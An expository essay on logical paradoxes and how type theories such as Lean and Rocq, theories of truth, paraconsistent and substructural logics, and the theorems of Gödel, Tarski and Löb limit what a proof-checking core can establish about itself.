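In type theory, a type paired with a well-ordering of its members takes the place of an ordinal. If Type contains itself, all such pairs form a type *W*, and *W* with its own order is one of the pairs in *W*. Lines 4 to 6 then follow as before. The paradox depends on a type that is defined by reference to all types and is itself one of them.

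Writing this out in a type theory takes a large proof, since it requires a good part of the theory of ordinals. Hurkens (1995), in *A simplification of Girard's paradox*, found a shorter one. He constructs a type *U* in which each member *x* comes with a collection of properties. Call *y* a predecessor of *x* if *y* has every property in the collection of *x*. Call a property inductive if it holds of every *x* whose collection contains it. Hurkens also defines a function *s* from *U* to *U* and a particular member of *U*, here called *w*. Rocq's *Library Coq.Logic.Hurkens*, which contains a machine-checked version, proves in effect the following:

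1. Every inductive property holds of *w*.
2. The property "*s*(*x*) is not a predecessor of *x*" is inductive.
3. So *s*(*w*) is not a predecessor of *w* (lines 1 and 2).
4. If a property *p* is in the collection of *w*, then the property "*s*(*x*) has *p*" is inductive.
5. So *s*(*w*) has every property in the collection of *w* (lines 1 and 4), which makes it a predecessor of *w*.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. The circularity is in *U*, whose definition refers to all types, and the proof applies that definition to *U* itself. As with Russell's property, evaluating the resulting proof term never reaches a final form. *A variation of Reynolds-Hurkens Paradox* (2023) adds that Hurkens's term evaluates to itself once the type annotations on its functions are removed.

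Universe levels prevent this circularity. In Lean, ordinary data types such as the whole numbers belong to Type 0, which belongs to Type 1, which belongs to Type 2, and so on. According to *Inductive Types*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, a newly declared type whose members each store a type from level *u* must itself be at level *u* + 1 or higher. The type of all well-ordered types at level *u* is therefore one level too high to be among its own members, so line 5 of Burali-Forti's argument fails. The argument then proves only that level *u* + 1 contains a longer well-ordering than any at level *u*, which is not a contradiction.

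Lean users cannot state that Type contains itself. *Girard's paradox*, a file in Lean's community mathematics library, mathlib, instead assumes functions that behave as if Type contained itself, and derives a contradiction from them. Rocq's library proves that Type is different from every smaller type.

Both systems make an exception for Prop, the universe of propositions. A statement about all propositions is itself a proposition, however large the collection it refers to. Lean compensates by limiting what a program may extract from a proof. For example, Lean accepts the declaration of a proposition Box whose proofs each store a proposition, but it doesn't let a program take the stored proposition out. Lean treats all proofs of Box as equal, including the one that stores True and the one that stores False, so a program that could extract their contents would yield True = False. A theorem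 in Rocq's library derives a contradiction from a Box that allows this extraction, even without treating its proofs as equal.

### Inductive types and recursive functions

Users of Lean can declare a new type by listing its constructors, the functions that build its members. This gives them another way to write Curry's sentence. Take a type Bad with a single constructor, mk, which accepts any function from Bad to False and returns a member of Bad:

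```
inductive Bad where
  | mk : (Bad → False) → Bad
```

Under the correspondence between proofs and programs, a function from Bad to False is a proof that Bad has no members, because False has none. If the kernel accepted the declaration, two lines would prove False:

```
def h : Bad → False := fun b => match b with | .mk f => f b
def oops : False := h (.mk h)
```

The function `h` takes any member `b` of Bad. Since mk is the only constructor, `b` must contain some function `f` from Bad to False, and applying `f` to `b` gives a member of False. So `h` is a function from Bad to False. The second line applies mk to `h` to get a member of Bad, then applies `h` to that member.

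The declaration makes Bad equivalent to "Bad implies False", which is the Liar. Replacing False with *P* would give Curry's sentence. The double use in Curry's line 3 appears here as `f b`, where the program gets `f` by opening `b` and then passes `b` to `f`. Evaluating `h (.mk h)` returns `h (.mk h)` again, so the calculation runs forever.

The positivity condition rules this out by forbidding a new type's name in the argument type of any function that its constructors take. In Bad → False, Bad is to the left of the arrow, so the kernel rejects the declaration. Lean's manual illustrates the rule with a variant whose constructor takes a function from Bad to Bad. Lists and trees pass the check because their constructors take smaller lists and trees directly.

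The name may also occur inside another inductive type, as in the nested types behind Lean's 2026 bug. The kernel then has to check whether the other type uses its parameter safely, which it cannot do for an unknown operation *f* on types. Lean therefore rejects a type Fix whose constructor takes a member of *f*(Fix). If *f*(*T*) is the type of lists of *T*, Fix is an ordinary tree type, but if *f*(*T*) is the type of functions from *T* to *T*, Fix is the manual's version of Bad.

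Recursive functions offer an even shorter route to a contradiction:

```
def f (n : Nat) : False := f n
```

The definition is circular because it defines the value of `f` at *n* as the value of `f` at *n*. The types still match, since if `f` takes a number to a member of False, so does the right-hand side. Then `f 0` would prove False.

Lean's kernel has no general recursion. Instead, each inductive type comes with a function called a recursor, which expresses the type's induction principle. To define a function on the whole numbers, a user supplies its value at 0 and a way to get from the value at *n* to the value at *n* + 1. For the function above, the value at 0 would have to be a proof of False, so the user cannot define it. Code outside the kernel translates users' recursive definitions into recursors, so the kernel only has to check types. Rocq's kernel instead checks that recursive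 calls are on smaller inputs.

### What the restrictions cost

None of these tests can recognise exactly the dangerous cases, so each excludes some harmless ones as well.

| Restriction | What it blocks | Something harmless it also excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Russell's set | A set of all sets, which some other set theories allow |
| Simple types | Russell's property | One identity function that applies to everything, itself included |
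| Tarski's hierarchy | The Liar and Curry's sentence | "No sentence is both true and untrue", stated about every level at once |
| Universe levels | Girard's paradox | One type of lists whose entries may be types from any level |
| Positivity | Bad | A type *T* whose constructor takes a function from *T* to a type with one member |
| Termination | `f n := f n` | A function that counts the steps of the Collatz process until it reaches 1 |

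The type in the positivity row is harmless because there is only one function from *T* to a type with one member, so *T* has exactly one member too. According to Lean's manual, its requirements reject some types that would not undermine consistency. In the last row, the function starts from a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Nobody has proved that this always reaches 1, so nobody can supply the termination argument that the direct definition needs. In both cases users can usually find another formulation, so these restrictions create extra work but rarely prevent users from formalizing the mathematics.

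Duplication was once a much bigger problem. Russell feared circular definitions of every kind, including those that define a thing by referring to a totality that contains it. He therefore divided the properties at each level into further orders, forming what logicians call the ramified hierarchy. In this system, a number is anything that has every property that 0 has and that passes from each number to the next. Because "every property" has to mean every property of some order, there are numbers of order 1, numbers of order 2 and so on. One can prove that the sum of two numbers of order *n* + 1 is a number of order *n*, but there seems to be no proof that the sum of two numbers of order *n* is also of order *n*. The real numbers also split into orders, and the least upper bound of a collection of reals may be of a higher order than its members.

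Kurt Gödel objected that this restriction has little motivation if sets exist independently of our definitions. W. V. Quine compared such a circular definition to identifying the most typical Yale man from averages that include his own scores, which is odd but hardly vicious. Most later systems dropped the restriction. Simple type theory, and hence HOL, forbids self-application but permits these definitions, so mathematicians can again work with a single kind of number.

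Universe levels bring back some duplication, but it is a much smaller nuisance than having several kinds of real number. A Lean user can write a definition once with a variable for the level, and the type of lists is defined this way. Lean's library still needs special versions of the one-member type and the empty type that can be placed at any level.

The limit on truth is more serious for a reasoning core. "Everything this core proves is true" is a statement about every sentence in the core's language, including any in which the statement itself appears. Tarski's hierarchy allows the statement only one level up, in a language with a truth predicate that the core lacks. If a second core works in that language, stating its soundness takes a third, and so on. A person outside the system can stop at any level they find convincing, but a system meant to establish its own soundness can't, because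 each level's soundness can only be stated at the next.

### Why this does not prove consistency

Each restriction above removes an assumption that a known derivation of a contradiction needs, but there could be other derivations. Henri Poincaré made this complaint about Zermelo's axiom of separation in 1909. He wrote that Zermelo, by starting from a set that already exists, had built a wall to keep troublemakers out without asking whether there were any inside.

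Types alone do not always prevent paradox. Frege already distinguished objects from properties of objects and from properties of properties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but his Basic Law V undid this protection by giving each property an object to stand for it. Martin-Löf's first type theory was also inconsistent, as was System U, the typed calculus in which Girard derived his paradox. Features that are safe separately can also produce a contradiction when combined. Rocq's library shows that this happens if Set, a universe of data types, may contain types defined by reference to all of Set and one also assumes classical logic for the types in it.

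A proof of consistency has to cover every possible derivation. For a calculus whose proofs are programs, one way to do this is to show that evaluation stops for every term the calculus allows. A proof of False would then evaluate to some final form, and if the calculus has no extra axioms, that form would have to begin with a constructor of False. False has no constructors, so there is no such proof. This argument fails for a calculus that accepts Bad, because `h (.mk h)` never reaches a final form. If the calculus includes ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, Gödel's work implies that it cannot prove that its own evaluation always stops.

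## Logics that allow paradoxical sentences but block the contradiction

Typed logics keep the Liar and Curry's sentence out of the language. Other logics allow such sentences but give up some of the inferences that lead from them to a contradiction. Kripke argued for this approach in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), on the ground that no test of a sentence's form can pick out the paradoxical ones. Suppose Jones says that most of Nixon's statements about Watergate are false. Normally anyone could check this by going through the statements. But suppose one of them is "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true", the rest are evenly split between true and false, and Jones has said nothing else about Watergate. Then Jones's statement is true if and only if it is false, although nothing in its wording reveals the problem.

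Tarski's hierarchy also handles such talk badly. If Dean and Nixon each say that everything the other says about Watergate is false, at most one remark can be at a higher level than the other, so at least one fails to cover the other. Yet if Dean has said one true thing about Watergate, Nixon's remark is plainly false. A proof assistant for pure mathematics can avoid such accidents, so the argument matters most for systems that reason about what others have said.

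### Truth-value gaps

Kripke uses a single truth predicate, which can apply to sentences that contain it, and leaves some sentences without a truth value. The rules for compound sentences come from Stephen Kleene. "Not *P*" has a value only if *P* has one. "*P* or *Q*" is true if at least one part is true, false if both parts are false, and otherwise undefined. "Everything is *F*" is true if every instance is true, false if at least one instance is false, and otherwise undefined. "If *P*, then *Q*" means "not *P*, or *Q*".

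Take a language in which every sentence already has a value, such as that of arithmetic, and add the predicate "true". Kripke gives the predicate its meaning in stages:

1. At stage 0, "true" is undefined for every sentence. The rules still settle sentences without the word, such as "2 + 2 = 4".
2. At stage 1, "true" holds of the sentences that came out true at stage 0, fails of those that came out false, and stays undefined for the rest. The rules now also settle "'2 + 2 = 4' is true".
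3. Each later stage does the same with the results of the stage before. No sentence loses or changes its value on the way, because under Kleene's rules, filling a gap in one part never alters a value that the whole already had.
4. After all the finite stages comes stage ω, which collects everything settled so far. Only then can the rules settle a claim such as "every sentence in the series '2 + 2 = 4', ''2 + 2 = 4' is true', and so on, is true". The stages continue from there.
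5. The sentences of the language form a set, so at some stage there are no new ones left to settle.

Kripke calls the result a fixed point, because another round of the procedure leaves it unchanged. In a fixed point, *S* and "*S* is true" are both true, both false or both undefined. Sentences that get a value in this construction are "grounded". The Liar is not grounded, because settling it would require first settling whether it is true. "This sentence is true" is ungrounded for the same reason, but one can start the construction by declaring it either true or false and still reach a fixed point. Kripke calls a sentence paradoxical if it has no value in any fixed point. The Liar is paradoxical, and so is Curry's sentence *k*, "if *k* is true, then *P*", when *P* is false.

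Curry's derivation fails at line 4, which concludes "if *k* is true, then *P*" because *P* follows from the supposition that *k* is true. If sentences can lack a truth value, that step is invalid, because the conclusion is undefined. Even "if *P*, then *P*" is undefined when *P* is. *Kripke's Theory*, a handout from MIT, points out that *S* and "*S* is true" always have the same status, but "*S* is true if and only if *S*" is not always true, so people who use the logic can't state its main principle in it.

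Kripke also describes a scheme by Bas van Fraassen that counts a sentence as true if it is true under every way of filling the gaps. This restores all the theorems of classical logic, including "*L* or not *L*" for the Liar *L*. Oddly, an "or" sentence can then be true when neither of its parts is.

A core needs axioms and rules in place of Kripke's infinite construction. In *Axiomatizing Kripke's Theory of Truth*, Halbach and Horsten (2006) compared two systems that provide them. KF, based on work by Solomon Feferman, describes Kripke's fixed points in classical logic and counts undefined sentences as not true. PKF, which Halbach and Horsten developed, uses the logic with gaps. Both start from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers.

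One measure of each theory's strength is the number of levels of Tarski's hierarchy that a classical theory needs to match it. The levels continue past the finite ones to ω, much later to ω<sup>ω</sup>, and far beyond that to ε₀, the limit of the series ω, ω<sup>ω</sup>, ω<sup>ω<sup>ω</sup></sup>, and so on. PKF matches the levels below ω<sup>ω</sup>, and KF matches those below ε₀. As a result, KF proves some statements about whole numbers that PKF can't, even though those statements don't contain the word "true".

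However, KF has a peculiar flaw in that it proves a sentence *L* and also proves that *L* is not true. Suppose *L* is true. Since *L* is the sentence "*L* is not true", KF's axioms imply that the negation of *L* is also true. Another axiom rules out a sentence and its negation both being true, so *L* is not true. This conclusion is *L* itself, so KF has also proved *L*.

William Reinhardt proposed keeping only those sentences *P* for which KF proves "*P* is true". All of them hold in every fixed point. He also hoped that each would have a proof in which every line passes the same test, but Halbach and Horsten showed that some do not. They conclude that PKF is the more natural theory of truth. Reinhardt's filter still seems the better choice for a reasoning core. It keeps all of KF's arithmetical theorems, because KF proves "*P* is true" for every purely arithmetical *P* that it proves. But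 users would have to accept proofs in which some intermediate lines fail Reinhardt's test.

### Truth-value gluts

In Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox (LP), from 1979, a sentence may be true, false or both, and it is accepted if it is true or both. LP treats the Liar as both true and false, rather than neither.

| *P* | *Q* | not *P* | *P* and *Q* | *P* or *Q* | if *P*, then *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
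| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | both | false | both | true | both |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
| both | true | both | both | true | true |
| both | both | both | both | both | both |
| **both** | **false** | **both** | **false** | **both** | **both** |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | both | true | false | both | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |

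These are Kleene's rules, with "both" in place of "undefined". The two logics differ only in that LP accepts sentences with the middle value. LP therefore keeps every tautology of classical logic, unlike Kleene's logic, but loses some of the most basic inferences, which Kleene's logic keeps.

The bold row shows how explosion fails. LP accepts *P* and "not *P*", since each has the value both, but it doesn't accept *Q*. Modus ponens, the step from *P* and "if *P*, then *Q*" to *Q*, fails in the same row. The conditional here is the material conditional, "not *P*, or *Q*". Modus ponens works by using *P* to rule out "not *P*", but in LP, accepting *P* doesn't rule out "not *P*". Priest could not have kept modus ponens and dropped only explosion, because "not *P*" entails "not *P*, or *Q*", and modus ponens would then give *Q* from that and *P*.

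If *P* is false, Curry's sentence *k* has the value "both" in LP. LP therefore accepts *k* and "*k* is true", but the derivation fails at line 3 because it uses modus ponens, which is invalid in LP.

LP's lack of modus ponens is a serious drawback, since most proofs consist largely of modus ponens steps. From *P* and "if *P*, then *Q*", LP lets one infer only the weaker "*Q*, or else *P* and not *P*". A long proof would collect many such exceptions. Someone confident that *P* is not contradictory can ignore the exception, but can't use LP to justify that confidence, because LP accepts "not both *P* and not *P*" even when *P* is both true and false.

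Relevant logics have a different conditional, for which modus ponens is valid. Robert Meyer used the relevant logic R to build R#, a version of Peano arithmetic. R keeps contraction, so adding an unrestricted truth predicate would bring back Curry's paradox. R# has no such predicate, and is interesting as a way to study ordinary arithmetic without explosion.

*Relevant Arithmetic* (Meyer, 2021), a reprint of a 1976 abstract, gives a very short proof that R# does not prove 0 = 1. The proof uses a number system with only 0 and 1, in which 1 + 1 = 0. An equation has the value "both" if its two sides are the same number, and false otherwise. A sentence is accepted if its value is true or "both". "If *P*, then *Q*" is false whenever *Q* has a lower value than *P*, so modus ponens never leads from accepted sentences to a rejected one. All the axioms are accepted. Even "0 is not 1 + 1" is accepted,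 because "0 = 1 + 1" has the value "both", and so does its negation. Every theorem is therefore accepted, and since 0 = 1 is false, it is not a theorem. *A Fresh Look at Relevant Number Theory* (Slaney, 2024) describes the same construction with five numbers. With a suitable choice of size, the construction shows that any given false equation between numbers is not a theorem.

By comparison, the consistency proof for HOL needed set theory. But Meyer's proof does not show that R# never proves both some other sentence and its negation. Meyer says this cannot be proved within R#, just as in the classical case.

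R# also turned out to be weaker than its designers had hoped. In *Whither relevant arithmetic?* (1992), Friedman and Meyer found a negation-free theorem of Peano arithmetic that R# can't prove. The theorem is false in the complex numbers, but every negation-free theorem of R# is true in them, because they satisfy a slightly weakened form of Peano arithmetic that proves all those theorems.

Fractions are also a problem for R#. In Slaney's example, 4/6 equals 2/3, so if 4/6 equals 1, then 2/3 equals 1. In whole numbers, this means that if 4 = 6, then 2 = 3. R# can't prove that conditional, because in the two-number world 4 = 6 is accepted and 2 = 3 is false. Slaney describes a repair, R♮, which adds the axiom that if 0 is the successor of some number, then 0 = 1. R♮ recovers the missing theorems of Peano arithmetic and allows fractions. But it also rules out every finite world except one with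 a single number, where all equations are accepted, so Meyer's proof, which relies on small worlds like the two-number one, no longer works.

### Doing without contraction

Without contraction, line 4 of Curry's derivation could only be "if *k* is true, then, if *k* is true, then *P*", with one condition for each use of the supposition. That sentence isn't *k*, so line 5 doesn't follow. For the same reason, the Liar and Russell's set don't produce a contradiction.

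Terui (2004), in *Light Affine Set Theory*, studies a set theory with unrestricted comprehension, so Russell's set exists. Terui proves the theory consistent by showing how to rewrite any proof as one that uses no lemmas. No rule can serve as the last step of a lemma-free proof of absurdity, so no such proof exists. In a logic with no contraction at all, it is easy to see that the rewriting must stop, because no step copies any part of the proof and so the proof keeps shrinking.

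In this theory, any formula can define a set, even if the formula refers to that set, so Terui can use self-reference to define addition and multiplication directly by recursion.

Without any contraction, such a theory can calculate particular values but proves few general laws. Terui therefore adds an operator, "!", which marks formulas that a proof may copy and has strict rules for its use. The functions on strings of 0s and 1s that the resulting theory can prove always give an answer are exactly those that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. These include addition and multiplication but not exponentiation. Mathematicians could hardly work under that limit, but it might suit someone who wants every proof to guarantee a reasonably fast program.

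The theory also can't include the usual principle that sets with the same members are equal, because adding it makes the theory inconsistent. Terui's replacement equates two sets only if their definitions are written identically, so the theory can't prove that the set of things that are *A* or *B* equals the set of things that are *B* or *A*.

It is also easy to break the theory by accident. The rule that !*P* implies *P* looks harmless, since a formula one may use many times should be usable once. With this rule, let *D* be equivalent to !(not *D*), which naive comprehension allows:

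1. Suppose !(not *D*), and copy it.
2. One copy gives *D*, by the definition of *D*. The other gives "not *D*", by the new rule. These contradict each other.
3. So *D*, which is equivalent to the supposition, also leads to a contradiction. This proves "not *D*" from no assumptions.
4. The theory allows "!" in front of anything proved from no assumptions, so !(not *D*) is a theorem, and by lines 1 and 2 it yields a contradiction.

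### Core Logic

Neil Tennant's Core Logic instead restricts how proofs combine. A proof is in normal form if it contains no detours, such as proving "if *P*, then *Q*" and immediately applying it to *P*. One can usually remove a detour by replacing each assumption of *P* in the proof of *Q* with the proof of *P*. In 1982 Tennant proposed that a derivation of a contradiction is paradoxical if the process of removing its detours never ends.

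The Liar passes this test. The last step of its derivation combines "*L* is not true" with "*L* is true", which creates a detour because the derivation has only just introduced the "not" that this step uses. Removing this detour creates another, in which the derivation goes from *L* to "*L* is true" and then back to *L*. Removing the second detour restores the original derivation, so the process never ends. The program `h (.mk h)`, built from the type Bad, ran forever in the same way.

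Core Logic accepts only proofs in normal form, so it cannot prove a contradiction from the Liar or an arbitrary *P* from Curry's sentence. It keeps modus ponens but drops explosion, the inference from *P* and "not *P*" to any *Q*. It allows the step from *P* to "*P* or *Q*", and the step from "*P* or *Q*" and "not *P*" to *Q*, but it does not allow the two to be chained to get *Q* from *P* and "not *P*". Tennant proved that ordinary reasoning loses little under this restriction. If one proof ends in a lemma and another uses it as a premise, some normal proof derives either the desired conclusion or a contradiction from the combined premises.

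That guarantee fails once the language has an unrestricted truth predicate. "*L* is true" and "*L* is not true" each have a normal proof, but their combination does not. A core that stores theorems and discards their proofs, as HOL Light's kernel does, would store both and could not detect why they must not be combined. To block the combination, it would have to keep every proof and normalise each combination, and normal proofs can be astronomically longer than proofs with lemmas.

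The test also flags some harmless proofs. One is the version of Russell's argument that uses Zermelo's separation to prove that *R*<sub>A</sub> is not in *A*. Marcel Crabbé found in 1974 that this proof also loops if separation is written as a pair of inference rules.

### Revenge

If the Liar is neither true nor false, as defenders of truth-value gaps hold, then it is not true, which is what it states. According to Gaifman (1992), the puzzle is that we can correctly conclude that a certain sentence is not true, but seem unable to say so without repeating that sentence or an equivalent one. Let *V* be the sentence "*V* is not true, or is neither true nor false". If *V* is true, then it is not true or is neither, which is impossible. If *V* is false or neither, then what it states is the case, so it is true. Adding another truth value doesn't help, because a new sentence can mention that value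 too.

Kripke replies that the language he constructs can't express the objection. In a fixed point, "the Liar is not true" is undefined. Someone who asserts it has reflected on the construction and is speaking a later, richer language. Kripke admits that this leaves the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy". He also considers making "true" false of every undefined sentence, as KF does. "The Liar is not true" can then be asserted, but the predicate no longer expresses truth for the language that contains it, so a metalanguage is still needed.

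Gaifman assigns truth values to particular occurrences of sentences, so the words "the sentence on line 1 is not true" may have no value on line 1 and be true on line 2. This matches what people seem to do when they comment on a paradox, but a proof checker relies on two copies of a formula being interchangeable.

Priest can accept *V* as another sentence that is both true and untrue, but he has trouble saying that a sentence is only false. In his logic, asserting "not *P*" doesn't rule out *P*, and neither does asserting "*P* is not true". Priest answers that rejecting a claim is a different act from asserting its negation. This works fairly well for a program, which can decline to accept *P*, but a rejection is not a formula, so a later proof can't use it as a premise.

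This means that a core built on one of these logics would still need a separate language to express at least some facts about its own verdicts, although it doesn't make the logics inconsistent.

### The Gödel Mirror

*Gödel Mirror* (Chan, 2025) presents a calculus, mechanized in Lean, that is supposed to turn paradoxes into stable structures. Its terms are built from two basic symbols, `base` and `self_ref`, and four wrappers: `node`, `cap`, `enter` and `named`, which attaches a label. A term counts as a paradox if it is a labeled `self_ref`. Chan represents the Liar as `self_ref` with the label "Liar". The main theorem is that such a term *t* becomes `cap`(*t*), then `enter`(*t*), then `node`(*t*). The rules then add more `node` wrappers forever.

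Chan calls this paraconsistent and a guarantee against explosion, but the calculus has no negation, propositions or notion of one thing following from another, so the question of explosion doesn't arise. The label "Liar" also has no effect, because a term labelled "snow is white" would go through the same three steps.

The rules as printed don't support all the theorems. According to one theorem, every term except `base` can take a step, but the rules make `self_ref` irreducible. According to another, a labelled term keeps its label at the front, but the first step on a paradox puts `cap` in front of the label. The step from `enter`(*t*) to `node`(*t*) requires that *t* not be a paradox, but in the main theorem it is one. In slides for a Lean workshop that October, Chan shows a different sequence that would avoid this last problem, in which each wrapper goes around the previous one. The Lean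 proofs may therefore be about different rules from the printed ones.

Chan acknowledges in the slides that the system doesn't solve paradoxes and that `self_ref` is still inside the term afterwards. Containing a contradiction this way is easy, since any program can label bad input and set it aside. A reasoner also needs rules for which conclusions it may still draw from everything else. LP and R# provide such rules, however inconvenient, but the Gödel Mirror doesn't.

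Srikanth and Ford (2026), in *Formalizing Paradoxes in Grounded Arithmetic using Isabelle/HOL*, study the same kind of sentence in a system that does have rules of inference. Grounded Arithmetic allows unrestricted recursive definitions, including circular ones that Lean rejects. It avoids inconsistency by checking terms during a proof instead of restricting definitions in advance. Srikanth and Ford used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that the Liar, Curry's sentence and "this sentence is true" are computations that never finish. This result is close to Kripke's idea that such sentences never receive a value, and ordinary proofs can still use the rules for terminating computations.

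## What the theorems of Gödel, Tarski and Löb rule out

A calculus that meets a few conditions cannot prove its own consistency, even if it blocks every known paradox. Kurt Gödel published this result in 1931. In 1955 Martin Löb worked out exactly which claims of the form "if this calculus proves *P*, then *P*" such a calculus can prove. People often apply these theorems to systems that don't meet the conditions.

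### What the theorems assume

The theorems concern a consistent theory *T* and make two further assumptions:

- A program can decide whether any given formula is an axiom of *T*. There may be infinitely many axioms, as in Peano arithmetic.
- *T* contains enough arithmetic. Gödel's first theorem needs only Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, and no induction. The usual proofs of his second theorem also need a weak form of induction.

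According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, *T* can be about something other than numbers, as long as arithmetic can be translated into it. The theorems therefore cover set theory and the calculi of HOL Light, Rocq and Lean.

Without these assumptions, the conclusions can fail. If we take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, the resulting theory is consistent and complete, but no program can recognise its axioms. The theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is also complete, and a program can settle every question in it. Both are also true of Euclidean geometry and of the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication. This is possible for the real numbers, even though they include the whole numbers, because no formula in the theory's language picks out the whole numbers.

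### How a sentence can refer to itself

Gödel coded formulas as numbers. As a small example, write S for "the number after", so that S0 is 1, and give each symbol a digit: 1 for 0, 2 for S, 3 for = and 4 for the variable *x*. The formula *x* = 0 then has the number 431. Replacing *x* with S0 gives S0 = 0, which has the number 2131. Substitution is therefore a calculation on numbers, which *T* can carry out.

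A proof is a list of formulas, so it can also be given a number, for instance by joining the formulas' numbers with the digit 9 between them. "Number *m* codes a proof of formula number *n*" is then a statement of arithmetic, and for any particular *m* and *n*, *T* can prove or disprove it by the same steps a proof checker uses. The provability predicate, written □*P*, is the formula "some number codes a proof of *P* in *T*".

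The diagonal lemma adds self-reference. For any property of numbers that *T* can express, there is a sentence *D* for which *T* proves "*D* if and only if *D*'s number has the property". Take the property of being even:

1. Let *B*(*x*) be the formula "putting the numeral for *x* in place of the variable in formula number *x* gives a sentence whose number is even".
2. *B* itself has a number. A real one would be very long, but suppose it is 500.
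3. Let *D* be the sentence *B*(500), i.e. "putting the numeral for 500 in place of the variable in formula number 500 gives a sentence whose number is even".
4. Formula number 500 is *B*, so the sentence that line 3 describes is *B*(500), which is *D*. So *D* holds if and only if *D*'s own number is even.

*D* is not paradoxical, and we can calculate whether it is true. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* uses the same steps, with any property in place of evenness. The lemma becomes powerful when the property involves provability.

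### Löb's theorem

Löb's proof uses three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions. The arrow means "implies".

- **D1.** If *T* proves *P*, then *T* proves □*P*.
- **D2.** *T* proves □(*P* → *Q*) → (□*P* → □*Q*).
- **D3.** *T* proves □*P* → □□*P*.

D1 holds because *T* can check any actual proof by calculation. D2 holds because a proof of *P* → *Q* and a proof of *P* combine into a proof of *Q*. D3 is D1 proved inside *T*, and it takes by far the most work to prove. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (Paulson, 2021) gives the first machine-checked proof of the second incompleteness theorem, which needs D3. Paulson started the project after a logician suggested that nobody had ever proved the theorem rigorously, and he came to sympathise with that view because most published proofs have substantial gaps. His proofs of both incompleteness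 theorems take under 12,400 lines. He used a theory of finite sets instead of Peano arithmetic to avoid formalising number theory inside *T*.

Löb's theorem states that if *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*. Assume that *T* proves □*P* → *P*. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence *S* that is provably equivalent to "if *S* is provable, then *P*". *T* then proves each of these lines:

1. *S* ↔ (□*S* → *P*) (diagonal lemma)
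2. *S* → (□*S* → *P*) (line 1)
3. □(*S* → (□*S* → *P*)) (line 2 and D1)
4. □*S* → □(□*S* → *P*) (line 3 and D2)
5. □*S* → (□□*S* → □*P*) (line 4 and D2)
6. □*S* → □□*S* (D3)
7. □*S* → □*P* (lines 5 and 6)
8. □*S* → *P* (line 7 and the assumption □*P* → *P*)
9. *S* (lines 1 and 8)
10. □*S* (line 9 and D1)
11. *P* (lines 8 and 10)

This is very close to Curry's derivation.

| | Curry | Löb |
|---|---|---|
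| Sentence | *k*: if *k* is true, then *P* | *S*: if *S* is provable, then *P* |
| First use of the supposition | "*k* is true" gives "if *k* is true, then *P*" | □*S* gives □(□*S* → *P*) |
| Second use of the supposition | "*k* is true" then gives *P* | □*S* gives □□*S*, and then □*P* |
| What else it takes to reach *P* | Nothing | □*P* → *P* |
| Outcome | Every *P* is provable | *P* is provable if □*P* → *P* is |

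Curry's argument would make a theory inconsistent because it proves any statement *P*. Löb's version derives only □*P* from □*S*, and *T* needs the further assumption □*P* → *P* to derive *P*. *T* stays consistent because it doesn't prove that assumption for false statements.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. If *T* proved that the hypothesis is true if it is provable in *T*, then *T* would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

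Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable, and Löb showed that it is. If *H* is such a sentence, then *T* proves □*H* → *H*, so by Löb's theorem *T* proves *H*.

### Incompleteness and the undefinability of truth

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which *P* is a contradiction ⊥, such as 0 = 1. Since *T* refutes ⊥, the formula □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent in *T* to "not □⊥", which states that *T* is consistent. If *T* proved this statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥. A consistent theory that satisfies the three conditions therefore cannot prove its own consistency. All known exceptions lack one of the assumptions.

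A theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory also proves its own consistency, by explosion. If a core proved its own consistency statement, with provability expressed in the standard way, the right response would be to stop using the core.

The second theorem also yields a theory that is consistent but not sound. Because a consistent *T* doesn't prove its own consistency, adding the axiom "*T* is inconsistent" produces no contradiction. The new theory is unsound because that axiom is false.

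The first incompleteness theorem uses a sentence *G* for which *T* proves "*G* if and only if not □*G*".

- If *T* proved *G*, it would prove □*G* by D1, and also "not □*G*" by the choice of *G*. So a consistent *T* doesn't prove *G*.
- If *T* proved "not *G*", it would prove □*G*, that some number codes a proof of *G*. But no number does, so *T* would be making a false claim that something exists, although it could check of each particular number that it fails. So *T* doesn't prove "not *G*" either, as long as it proves no false claims of this kind.

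In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency alone is enough, by using a more complicated sentence equivalent to "for every proof of this sentence, there is a proof of its negation with a smaller number".

*G* is true if *T* is consistent, since no number then codes a proof of *G* in *T*. A theory with *G* as an axiom proves *G* trivially, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the common conclusion that some truths are beyond any proof. For a theory as strong as ZFC, though, settling such a sentence takes axioms that go beyond ordinary mathematics.

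Some of the unprovable statements are natural. Goodstein's theorem states that every sequence of whole numbers built by a certain rule eventually reaches 0. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that it can't be proved in Peano arithmetic. A core limited to Peano arithmetic could therefore never prove that a program that computes any such sequence until it reaches 0 always stops.

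Tarski's undefinability theorem applies the diagonal lemma to truth. Suppose *T* had a formula True for which it proved "True(*A*) if and only if *A*" for every sentence *A* of its language. The diagonal lemma would give a sentence *L* for which *T* proves "*L* if and only if not True(*L*)". *T* would then prove "True(*L*) if and only if not True(*L*)", so it would be inconsistent. The liar paradox therefore becomes a proof that a consistent *T* has no such formula, just as the barber story shows that there is no such barber.

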